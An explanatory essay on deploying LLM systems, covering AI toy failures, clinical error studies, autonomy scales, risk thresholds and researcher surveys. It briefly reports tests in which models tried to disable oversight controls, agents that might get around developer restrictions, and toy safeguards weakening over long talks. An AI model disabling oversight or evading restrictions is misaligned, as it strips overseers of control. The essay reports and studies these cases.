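# Where LLM systems are safe to deploy: what researchers disagree about and what the evidence shows

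## What "safe to deploy" means and what varies between uses

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from very large collections of writing. Companies turn LLMs into products such as chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT, tutoring programs, tools that draft a doctor's replies to patients, and agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little or no supervision. Deployment means making one of these products available for real use, whether to the public, to professionals or inside an organisation. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs are safe to deploy for uses such as medical advice, therapy, companionship, tutoring, legal work, military planning and agents that act on their own.

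Many people already rely on general chatbots for advice. Practical advice has overtaken writing as the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1%, according to OpenAI data reported in October in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). Health is the biggest single subject, at about one conversation in ten, in Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which studied a year of ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States. Over 200 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health or wellness, according to OpenAI figures cited in The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*. At that scale, even very low rates of harm matter. If wrong answers harmed one in 10,000 of those people (an invented rate), 20,000 people would be harmed each week. Low rates of benefit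 matter for the same reason, so a mistaken refusal to deploy could also leave many people without useful help.

### The model and the system around it

An LLM system is a language model together with its instructions, tools, interface and human reviewers, as people use it in practice. Natanzi and Tang (2026) define the term in almost the same way in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, but also include stored memory and monitoring software. The distinction between a model and a system matters because one model can be part of many systems.

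Kumma, a teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy, is a good example. It first ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. In November 2025, the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund published toy tests in its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The bear had held sexually explicit conversations and explained where to find knives (eNCA, *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*). OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, 2025). OpenAI also warns that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, as two US senators noted (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, said that "underneath these toys are chatbots meant for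 adults" (ConsumerAffairs, *Toy safety concerns are changing*).

Some of the toys' failures came from parts of the product other than the model. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* describes PIRG's 2026 tests, in which a toy rabbit's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes of talk and a toy panda's after 30 to 40. The panda also had long-term memory, and switching the toy off and on did not restore its safeguards, so a conversation with an older sibling could affect what a younger child heard later.

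Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, measured how much a model's safety depends on the setup around it. They gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, which differed in the reference material supplied with each question. When given only the question, the models made a high-risk error (a wrong choice that could plausibly lead to meaningful clinical harm) 12.0% of the time. The rate fell to 2.6% when the question came with a short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer, but a hospital couldn't use this setup in practice because it requires someone who already knows the answer. When software instead retrieved passages from a radiology reference site, which a hospital could do, the rate was 9.6%.

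Across the experiment, the condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family for 8%. Much of that 45% probably comes from the two conditions that included the clinician's explanation, because retrieval changed the error rate by only about two percentage points. Wind and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for other medical specialties, and their experiment has no bearing on law or teaching.

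The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general argument in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email whose link leads to a malicious page. A model that drafts the email has no access to the page, so the only way to make it refuse all phishing is to make it refuse to write emails. Their essay is mainly about deliberate misuse. It excludes overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they say studying models makes sense. A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts part of the argument but objects to the blanket claim, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting.

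*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) names the two approaches. Upstream safety concerns what a model can do in any setting, such as produce instructions for a bomb. Downstream safety concerns a system in its context of use, the way engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Whether a use is safe to deploy is mostly a downstream question, and the model is one factor in the answer.

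### What differs from one use to another

Six terms describe most of what changes between one deployment and the next.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The field of use, such as medicine, law, education or warfare | Explaining a lease is a legal use; explaining a blood test is a medical one |
| Autonomy | How much a system does without a person approving each step | A program that sends emails has more autonomy than one that drafts them |
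| Stakes | How bad and how reversible the harm from an error would be | A bad film recommendation wastes an evening; a wrong insulin dose can kill |
| User vulnerability | Circumstances, such as illness, youth, isolation or poverty, that make the same output more harmful to one user than to another | Tips on skipping meals are harmless to most adults and dangerous to someone with anorexia |
| Comparator | What people would use or do if the LLM system were not available | For a parent with a feverish child at 3 a.m., a web search or a wait until morning |
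| Human oversight | Review by a person who can notice and stop an error before it does harm | A pharmacist checks a drafted prescription before the patient gets it |

The comparator, meaning what people would use instead of the LLM, is the easiest of these to forget. Many people who ask ChatGPT about their health could not realistically see a doctor instead. Seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, and rural users send nearly 600,000 health messages a week, according to OpenAI figures in Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT becomes a new waypoint in the patient journey*.

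Human oversight also varies. Usually a person checks the model's work, but *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool, AI Consult, that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. While a clinician records a visit, the tool runs in the background and gives feedback. The clinician still makes every decision.

### From a wrong answer to a harm

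A wrong answer harms nobody until someone acts on it. The expected harm from one answer is therefore a product of three quantities:

expected harm = chance that the answer is wrong × chance that nobody catches the error before someone acts on it × severity of the result

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a system's answers to patients are wrong. Without a reviewer, 2,000 wrong answers in every 100,000 reach a patient. With a reviewer who misses 10% of the wrong answers, 200 do, so the risk is ten times lower with the same model.

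The 10% is generous to the reviewer. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts with no edits at all, epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds, while 75% of them considered the drafts safe. With a miss rate of two thirds, 1.3% of answers in the invented example would be wrong and reach the patient, so the reviewer would remove only a third of the errors. This was a small simulation with four faulty drafts, and a real clinic could do better or worse. (Errors made up more than a fifth of the drafts. Where they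 are rarer, reviewers may pay less attention.)

Review also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that a team there analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and concluded that errors in AI drafts can take up doctors' time.

Multiplying the three averages can mislead when errors differ in kind. In another invented example, 1,900 of 100,000 answers contain trivial errors, scored at 1 point of severity each, and 100 contain grave errors, scored at 100 points each. A reviewer misses 5% of the trivial errors and half of the grave ones, perhaps because the grave ones are subtle. The overall miss rate is 7.25%, which looks better than the 10% above. Multiplying the averages gives about 860 points of harm, but calculating the harm for each kind of error and adding the results gives 5,095.

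The radiology experiment gives some evidence that dangerous errors can be hard to spot. Wind and colleagues scored a model's confidence by how consistently it chose the same option when they repeated a question. Without reference material, confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. A reviewer who checked only the inconsistent answers would miss many of the high-risk errors.

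### One chatbot, four changes

The table uses the example of a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. In the first row, a healthy adult asks about a cold, reads the reply and decides what to do, so the user is the only check on the reply. Each later row changes one factor. All the numbers are invented. Severity runs from 1 point (a minor nuisance) to 100 (lasting injury or death).

| Version | Wrong answers | Errors nobody catches | Severity | Harm per 1,000 answers |
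|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 2% | 50% | 1 | 10 |
| Domain: diet and supplements instead of colds | 6% | 50% | 1 | 30 |
| Autonomy: the chatbot books and cancels appointments itself | 2% | 100% | 1 | 20 |
| Stakes: chest pain instead of a cold | 2% | 50% | 100 | 1,000 |
| User vulnerability: a frail user who lives alone | 2% | 80% | 4 | 64 |

If a health service tolerated up to 25 points, it would accept the starting version and the one that handles appointments, and reject the other three. Adding a nurse who misses only 10% of errors would cut the chest-pain figure to 200, still far over the limit, although the same oversight would be ample for colds.

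There is some evidence behind each kind of change. On domain, the study that The Spokesman-Review covered, from the journal *BMJ Open*, put health questions to five popular chatbots. The researchers judged about half the answers problematic and almost 20% highly problematic. The chatbots did better on vaccines and cancer and worse on stem cells and nutrition, so "medicine" is too coarse a label for predicting an error rate. (A rate of 50% is also a long way from the invented 2%, and much depends on what a rater counts as problematic.)

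Autonomy mainly affects whether someone can catch an error before it causes harm. A person can question bad advice before acting on it, but has no chance to object if a program has already cancelled an appointment. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to change a database.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how a user's vulnerability affects whether an answer is rated safe. They collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models of 2025. A fourth model scored each answer's safety on a seven-point scale, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be. The answers averaged 5 ("safe") when the scoring model had no information about the user, but the same answers scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable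 user. For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed level or rose.

Telling the chatbot more about the user helped only partly. Including up to five personal details in the question raised scores for highly vulnerable users to almost 4, but a gap of about a point remained between scoring with and without the profile. The effect had the same direction for all three models and in both domains. Its size is much less certain because no human experts checked the scores.

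Isolated or poor users have more to lose from a wrong answer, but they often have the worst alternatives too. Suppose the frail user in the table would otherwise wait until morning, with an expected harm of 90 points. The chatbot would exceed the 25-point limit and still leave that user better off. Whether to judge it by the limit or by comparison with the user's alternative is a question of principle that measuring the chatbot can't settle.

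### Four things people disagree about

"AI toys are unsafe" can be a claim about how the toys behave now, how they will behave in a few years, what is good for children, or who should have to produce the evidence. The same is true of claims about therapy chatbots or military planning tools. The four claims are easier to tell apart with toys because people openly dispute each one.

Some disagreements are about present facts, meaning how often a system fails, who uses it and what happens to them. PIRG's researchers showed that some toys can turn sexually explicit, but Cross said this took extended questioning. The tests do not show how often it would happen with a three-year-old. If people disagree about whether it would be common or rare, records of children's actual conversations could show how often it happens.

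People can agree on every present fact and still differ in their forecasts of how systems will change, and so on whether a rule written today will make sense in 2030. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that Kumma and a robot called Miko 3 improved between the 2025 and 2026 tests, while the toy rabbit failed for the second year running. Those results could support either optimism or pessimism.

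People's values determine which outcomes they count as harms and how much each one matters. In an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews, Cross called failed safeguards fixable and distinguished them from "the problems when the tech gets too good", such as a toy that presents itself as a child's best friend. A toy could pass every test for explicit content and still trouble a parent who does not want a machine in that role. Research on child development could inform that parent, but a lower error rate would not address the objection.

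The last dispute is about who bears the burden of proof while the evidence is thin. In November 2026 New York's governor signed a five-year ban on toys with built-in AI companions for children aged 12 and under, starting in February 2027. ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years* reports that the Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, opposes moratoriums and favours studying the toys' safety. Both sides could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether to allow sales while researchers look for harm. The industry's approach would allow them, while the ban keeps the toys off the shelves until it lapses or legislators change it.

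## Arguments from principle about autonomy, comparison and burden of proof

Many disagreements about deployment start before anyone has measured an error rate. Someone who thinks a machine should never choose whom to kill will object however rarely it would choose wrongly. Others would allow every product until there is proof of harm, which includes products that nobody has studied. These arguments still rest on assumptions, including some factual ones that could turn out to be false.

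### How much control to hand to an agent

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow with the control a user cedes to an agent. They sort systems into five levels by what the model controls. At the lowest level, a program prints the model's output. At the second, the model picks between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses which tools to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the top level, it writes new code and runs it. They call only this level fully autonomous and think nobody should build it. They think agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk, depending on the task and on what the people actually do.

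Their argument starts from the fact that language models make mistakes that look correct. An agent takes many steps, so early mistakes affect later steps. (With an invented error rate of 1% per step, and independent errors, a 50-step task would contain at least one mistake about 40% of the time.) An agent with broad access to a user's computer can also do most of what the user could do, such as delete files or spend money, without setting off an alarm. Up to the fourth level, developers decide which code the agent can run, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. Once the agent writes its own code, it can do things they never anticipated, perhaps including getting around their restrictions.

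Mitchell and colleagues considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety. They expect some gains, mainly in efficiency and in how well results fit the user, but also growing risks to safety, security and privacy. They found no clear benefit in going all the way to full autonomy. They drew on earlier research, product descriptions and news articles and did not measure accident rates at the five levels of autonomy, so their claim that risk rises with autonomy is a reasoned prediction.

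They also leave unclear which products they would rule out. Their text describes a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but their list of levels requires only that it write and run new code. A coding agent that works inside a sandbox (a closed-off part of a computer) meets the list's description but arguably not the text's. Coding agents are now common, so a ban based on the list would cover a lot of software that people already use. If the ban were based on the text, whether it covered a sandboxed agent would depend on how well the sandbox confined it.

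In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion but define a fully autonomous system differently, as one that develops its own objectives and operates without responsible human oversight. They give 12 arguments, ranging from job losses to a threat to humanity's existence. For one of the stronger arguments, they cite tests in which leading models tried to disable oversight controls after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. For a weaker one, they cite the OECD's count of AI incidents, which rose from under 100 to over 600 in the period after ChatGPT's launch. The OECD counts incidents that the press reports, so the count would rise with the number of users and with journalists' interest even if each system became safer.

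Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as something developers choose, separately from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple one has high autonomy if it runs calculations in the background all day with nobody watching. They illustrate this with a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, keeping the model, the tools and the request the same and changing only the user's role.

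| Level | User's role | How the user and the agent handle the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree on a plan and divide the work; the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for direction; the user can comment or pause it but not take over |
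| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can read its logs and has an emergency off-switch |

An agent can rank high on one scale and lower on the other. An agent that writes new code but waits for approval before running it would be at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but at level 4 or below on Feng and colleagues' scale. One that uses a fixed set of tools with nobody involved would be at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, but one level below the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. The claim that "fully autonomous agents are too dangerous" can therefore refer to different agents, depending on the scale used.

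Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion depends on human control removing more risk than it adds. That is less obvious if reviewers resemble the primary care doctors in Biro's simulation, who missed two thirds of the faulty AI drafts. Reviewers can also do damage by overruling a system that was right. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *m* the share of those errors that the reviewer misses, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Then:

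error rate after review = *em* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review lowers the error rate only if *f*, the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly changes, is below *e*(1 − *m*)/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the system's error rate and *m* is the share of its errors the reviewer misses. If the system is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer misses two thirds of its errors, the limit is 0.68%, or about one correct decision in 147. A more accurate system is harder for the same reviewer to improve, because the limit falls with the error rate. At 0.2% errors, it is about one in 1,500.

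This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, so it undervalues reviewers who catch rare disasters. Mitchell and colleagues recount that in 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the alarm was false by cross-checking different warning systems. Catching one such error outweighs many spoiled routine decisions. However, those people had a second source of information, and an officer with a single screen would have had nothing to check it against.

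Unreliable reviewers weaken the case for having a person approve every step, but the case for keeping the power to stop an agent mostly holds, because an off-switch that nobody uses in normal operation doesn't override any correct decisions. Feng and colleagues allow that an agent might do better alone when the material is too complex for its user to follow, although they expect the risks of level 5 autonomy to outweigh the benefits in most cases.

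Unreliable reviewers could also be a reason to deploy less. Feng and colleagues worry about "rubber stamping", where a bored user approves everything. They point out that an agent that needs only a simple click of approval to do something risky is about as risky as one that can do it alone. Someone who accepted a level 4 agent because of the approver should then reconsider whether to deploy it. Adewumi and colleagues list blind trust in AI among their reasons for requiring human oversight, but people who trust a system blindly make poor overseers, and the paper doesn't resolve this difficulty. Researchers can measure how well reviewers perform, and randomised trials in medicine have begun to test whether clinicians act on warnings.

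### Better than the alternative, or safe enough

A fixed risk limit and a comparison with the alternative led to opposite conclusions about the frail user's chatbot. Either can serve as a general rule for deciding what to deploy. Under the comparison rule, a system is fit to deploy if people would do better with it than with the alternative. Under the threshold rule, a company or regulator refuses any use whose risk is above a set level, whatever its benefits.

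Suppose, with invented numbers, that an LLM service could advise all 100,000 people in a region, while human advisers are safer but reach only 40,000.

| Situation | People | Rate of severe outcomes | Severe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the service: everyone uses it | 100,000 | 0.2% | 200 |
| Without it: people who get human advice | 40,000 | 0.1% | 40 |
| Without it: people who get no advice | 60,000 | 0.5% | 300 |

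There are 340 severe outcomes without the service and 200 with it. People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whether to deploy the service. Under the comparison rule it should go ahead because it would prevent 140 severe outcomes, but under a threshold of 0.15% it should not, because its rate is 0.2%.

The best argument for the comparison rule is that refusing to approve a service also harms people. Without the service, the region's overall rate is 0.34%, more than twice the threshold. Nobody applies the threshold to that situation, but only because it doesn't require approval.

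The rule requires a good estimate of what happens to people who get no advice, and they are often the hardest to study because they may never appear in any records. The service would do more harm than good if their true rate were below about 0.27% rather than 0.5%, or if human advisers reached more than 75,000 people.

The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. Severe outcomes fall from 300 to 120 among the 60,000 people without advice, but double from 40 to 80 among the 40,000 who switch from a human adviser to the LLM. Offering the service only to people with no other advice would bring the total down to 160, which is lower than either option in the table. This restriction might be hard to enforce, because a chatbot is cheaper and quicker than an appointment. The service would also still exceed the threshold, because its own rate would remain 0.2%.

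Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) recommend a narrower comparison in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They propose studying marginal risk, meaning the additional risk from AI compared with existing technologies such as search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same in their AI Snake Oil essay, and they find that marginal risk varies with the type of harm. In early 2024 they considered the marginal risk of openly released models low for the automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without consent. Models have since become much better at finding software flaws, so the first assessment would need redoing. Marginal risk covers only added harm, so a full comparison also has to count the benefit to people who would otherwise get no help.

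Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, defend the strictest form of the threshold rule. They write that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit could justify them. They mainly mean large-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or discrimination against large numbers of people. Their recommendations follow a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 AI companies committed to defining the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable.

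Raman and colleagues object to comparison mainly because risk can build up over time. If developers compare each new model with those already available, every release can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still seem acceptable. If each release added a hypothetical 10% to the risk, ten releases would make it 2.6 times as high. Raman and colleagues also want a margin of safety, with the limit set well below the level they fear, because risk estimates are uncertain and people can get around most safeguards. They suggest that in areas such as healthcare and lending, regulators could bar some uses simply because the estimates are too uncertain.

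The objection about gradual increases is strong when a model is compared with another AI model. It is much weaker when the comparison is with a night without any advice, because that does not get more dangerous with each release. Thresholds can also include comparisons. A model crosses Raman and colleagues' proposed limit for weapons when it is substantially more useful to an attacker than internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. They too want regulators to weigh risks against benefits when the risks are below the intolerable level. They write mostly about the developers of general models, so applying a strict threshold to one advice service extends their view.

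A threshold could still be the better rule for the advice service if it pushed the developer to improve the service. Suppose the figures in the table are for one year, and a refusal leads the developer to spend a year cutting the rate from 0.2% to 0.15%. The delay results in 140 additional severe outcomes, and the improved service then prevents 50 more a year than the original would have. It makes up for the delay after 2.8 years of use, provided that the developer would not have made the improvement anyway. Whether developers respond like this is an empirical question.

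Another defence is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, each of the 40 additional severe outcomes among people who used to have a human adviser counts for more than each of the 180 that the service prevents elsewhere. How much more is a matter of values, but each would have to count about 4.5 times as much (180 divided by 40) to cancel the benefit. That is a high ratio, although some people would accept it.

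Thresholds make the most sense for catastrophes, where a single event could outweigh all the benefits the system had brought until then. When a service harms some individuals and helps others, I expect most people would want some comparison.

### Acts that only people should perform

Improving a system until it meets a threshold would not satisfy someone who thinks that certain acts belong to people alone. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, took this position in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He thought it wrong to give a computer the work of a judge or a psychotherapist, even if it could do the work, because these roles involve respect and understanding between people.

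The reasons differ between acts. In therapy, part of what helps may be that another person has listened and cares what happens next, and a program that produces the same words doesn't provide that. A judge owes a defendant reasons and has to answer for the sentence, so it isn't enough to reach the sentence a good judge would have reached. The argument about killing is that whoever takes a life should be able to understand what that means and bear the guilt if it was wrong.

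The debate about weapons is the most developed. Adewumi and colleagues cite an open letter, signed by over 4,900 AI and robotics researchers, that calls for a ban on autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They also review several academic arguments, which depend on accuracy to different degrees. O'Connell supports a ban partly because nobody knows how to make such weapons reliably safe, and that reason would disappear if somebody found out. Asaro is concerned that leaders will go to war more readily when their own soldiers are not at risk. This could happen with perfectly accurate weapons, but it is a prediction about how leaders behave, and it could be wrong. Hauer reports a view that an ethical agent needs free will and consciousness, neither of which AI has. Only this last argument would apply to any weapon, however accurate and whatever its effect on politics. (It also assumes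 an answer to a disputed question about machine minds.)

The most direct reply is about consequences. Riesen, whom Adewumi and colleagues cite as an opponent, makes a moral case for autonomous weapons that can reliably follow the laws of war. If such weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, an army that refused to use them would be accepting more civilian deaths so that a person made each decision. Adewumi and colleagues respond that Riesen does not say whose laws the weapons would follow or how anyone would verify their reliability. These are good practical objections, but someone could in principle answer both, and the moral question would remain.

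Another reply appeals to consent, and it works better for therapy than for the other two acts. An adult can choose to talk to a chatbot, knowing what it is, while the target of an attack has no choice and a defendant usually has little. A supporter of chatbot therapy can also fully concede the point about relationships. If therapy by definition requires a person, a chatbot is not doing therapy, but it may still make someone less distressed, and we still have to decide whether to allow it. The objection is then mostly to calling the product a therapist, or to replacing human therapists with it where they are available.

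In the advice example, a non-delegation rule means accepting 340 severe outcomes instead of 200 so that only people give this kind of advice, unless the region can train more advisers. Many people would accept a similar increase in harm to keep machines from deciding whom to execute, but far fewer would accept it to keep them from giving advice about a rash.

Human oversight also has a different purpose here, which is to make a person responsible for the decision. A reviewer who catches no errors is useless in the earlier calculation but may still serve this purpose, though only if the decision is really theirs. In work that Adewumi and colleagues cite, the robotics researcher Noel Sharkey treats the power to suspend an attack as part of meaningful human control. An officer who approves every target on a list has that power but does not use it, and it is hard to see what the approval adds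 morally.

### Who has to produce the evidence

AI policy researchers have debated a more general version of the question raised by New York's toy ban, mostly when discussing laws on powerful models.

Bommasani and colleagues want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy. Writing during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models, they argued that major legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers do not clearly understand the risks. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a similar complaint about new technology in general, that the instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the justification for it. In the advice service example, a legislature that looked only at the 200 severe outcomes among users and banned the service would cause 140 more.

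Bommasani and colleagues want governments to act in the meantime. They support more transparency from developers, reporting of harms after release, and a "blueprint" that matches possible discoveries to policy responses in advance. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* likens the blueprint to if-then commitments, in which a developer promises particular safeguards if a model turns out to have a particular capability. This approach is attractive because people who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

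Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before acting makes the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also much easier to study than others, and a record without accidents can be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

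Casper and colleagues add that industries have delayed regulation before by calling for more evidence, and their main examples are tobacco and fossil fuels. They also note that five of the 17 people who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had commercial affiliations that the proposal did not disclose. Those affiliations are a reason to read the proposal carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong. The tobacco industry's bad faith also doesn't show that everyone who asks for more evidence is stalling.

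Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it, for instance by making them document risks. A ban on therapy chatbots would be substantive, while a duty to report suicides among their users would be a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence at fairly low cost. They list 15 measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

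The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want developers to disclose more and someone to track harms after release. They differ mainly on how much proof a government needs before it forbids something.

Raman and colleagues go further and put the burden on developers, who would have to present a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). They also describe two ways to check a result against a threshold, using either the average estimate or the top of the range of plausible values. When data are thin, this choice determines whether the risk of error falls on the people the system could harm or on the developer.

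Suppose 10,000 people try an advice service and 10 have severe outcomes. The estimated rate is 0.1%, which is under a limit of 0.15%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the service fails the stricter test, which requires the whole interval to be under the limit. If 100,000 people tried it and 100 had severe outcomes, the interval would end at about 0.12% and the service would pass both tests. By then, 100,000 people would have used a system that nobody had shown to be safe. Strict proof of safety can therefore require something close to full deployment, which defeats the purpose of requiring proof first.

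Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of precaution for broader reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that policy should reduce uncertainty and build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence to make things worse. Part of their case is that technology spreads slowly, in three stages that Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, summarises as invention, the making of useful products, and wide adoption. A law firm may well take years to change how it works, but a person with a worrying symptom can start using a chatbot immediately, so slow adoption offers much less protection in consumer advice.

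The journalist Derek Thompson disagreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about risk in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He argued that AI's dangers can surprise even its developers, which could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government procedures. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which could have held back online banking and commerce. Courts and officials eventually reversed those restrictions. They propose paying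 people to find security flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, rather than restricting models.

Waiting for harm to appear has its own drawbacks, and it is possible to anticipate harm without guessing wildly. *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar, defends reasoning about future harms within the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about AI now. The prediction that some lonely users will become dependent on a companion chatbot seems to fall within that range.

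Most of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument concerns misuse, such as hacking and biological weapons, and it is much weaker against rules on bad advice. If a legislature banned therapy chatbots after reports of injured users, the ban would hardly be extraordinary by their own criteria. The harm would already have happened, at least in some cases, and passing a statute is the normal procedure. The company selling the chatbot would also be directly involved in the harm, unlike a company whose model a hacker misuses. The ban could still be a bad idea if the users had no other source of help.

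The claim that safety is not a property of a model affects who has to prove what. If it is right, showing that a model can produce dangerous text is not enough to justify banning it everywhere, and a developer can't use general safety tests to show a hospital that the model is safe for its patients. Someone has to produce evidence about the hospital's own system, which the developer may know very little about.

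## What surveys of AI researchers show about acceptable uses

Surveys show that most people who build and study AI think well of the technology in general. But most surveys cover AI as a whole, and answers are much more divided in the few that cover particular uses. This disagreement about which uses are safe makes disputes about the burden of proof matter more.

### Views of AI as a whole

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports survey answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. A University College London team ran the survey in June and July 2024 and believes it is the largest of AI researchers so far. Of those who answered, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks outweigh the benefits. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public, the figures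 were 57% and 28%.

The 87% figure may overstate researchers' enthusiasm because it includes people who think the benefits and risks are about equal. It is also little help in judging support for any one use, since it could include a researcher who welcomes AI in drug discovery but would ban therapy chatbots.

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors to take their survey. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started it, but the analysis includes only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. With that many answers, chance alone would move the share who think the risks outweigh the benefits, which was 9%, by about one percentage point. The bigger problem is that people who replied may differ from people who didn't. If researchers who hold this view were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 17%. To make up half the field, they would have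 to be a tenth as likely to reply, which is hard to believe. The survey is therefore good evidence that pessimists were a minority in 2024, but weak evidence of how small the minority was.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, found a similar gap between experts and the public in the United States. It compared 2024 surveys of 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences and 5,410 adults. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

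The experts also disagreed with each other, with 63% of the men positive and 36% of the women. Nobody has reliable figures on who works in AI, so Pew could not weight the answers to match the field, and the overall figure of 56% positive depends on who happened to reply. With equal numbers of men and women, that figure would have been just under 50%. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI. That sample was 81% male, which probably made it more optimistic, but 77% worked at universities or research organisations, which may have had the opposite effect.

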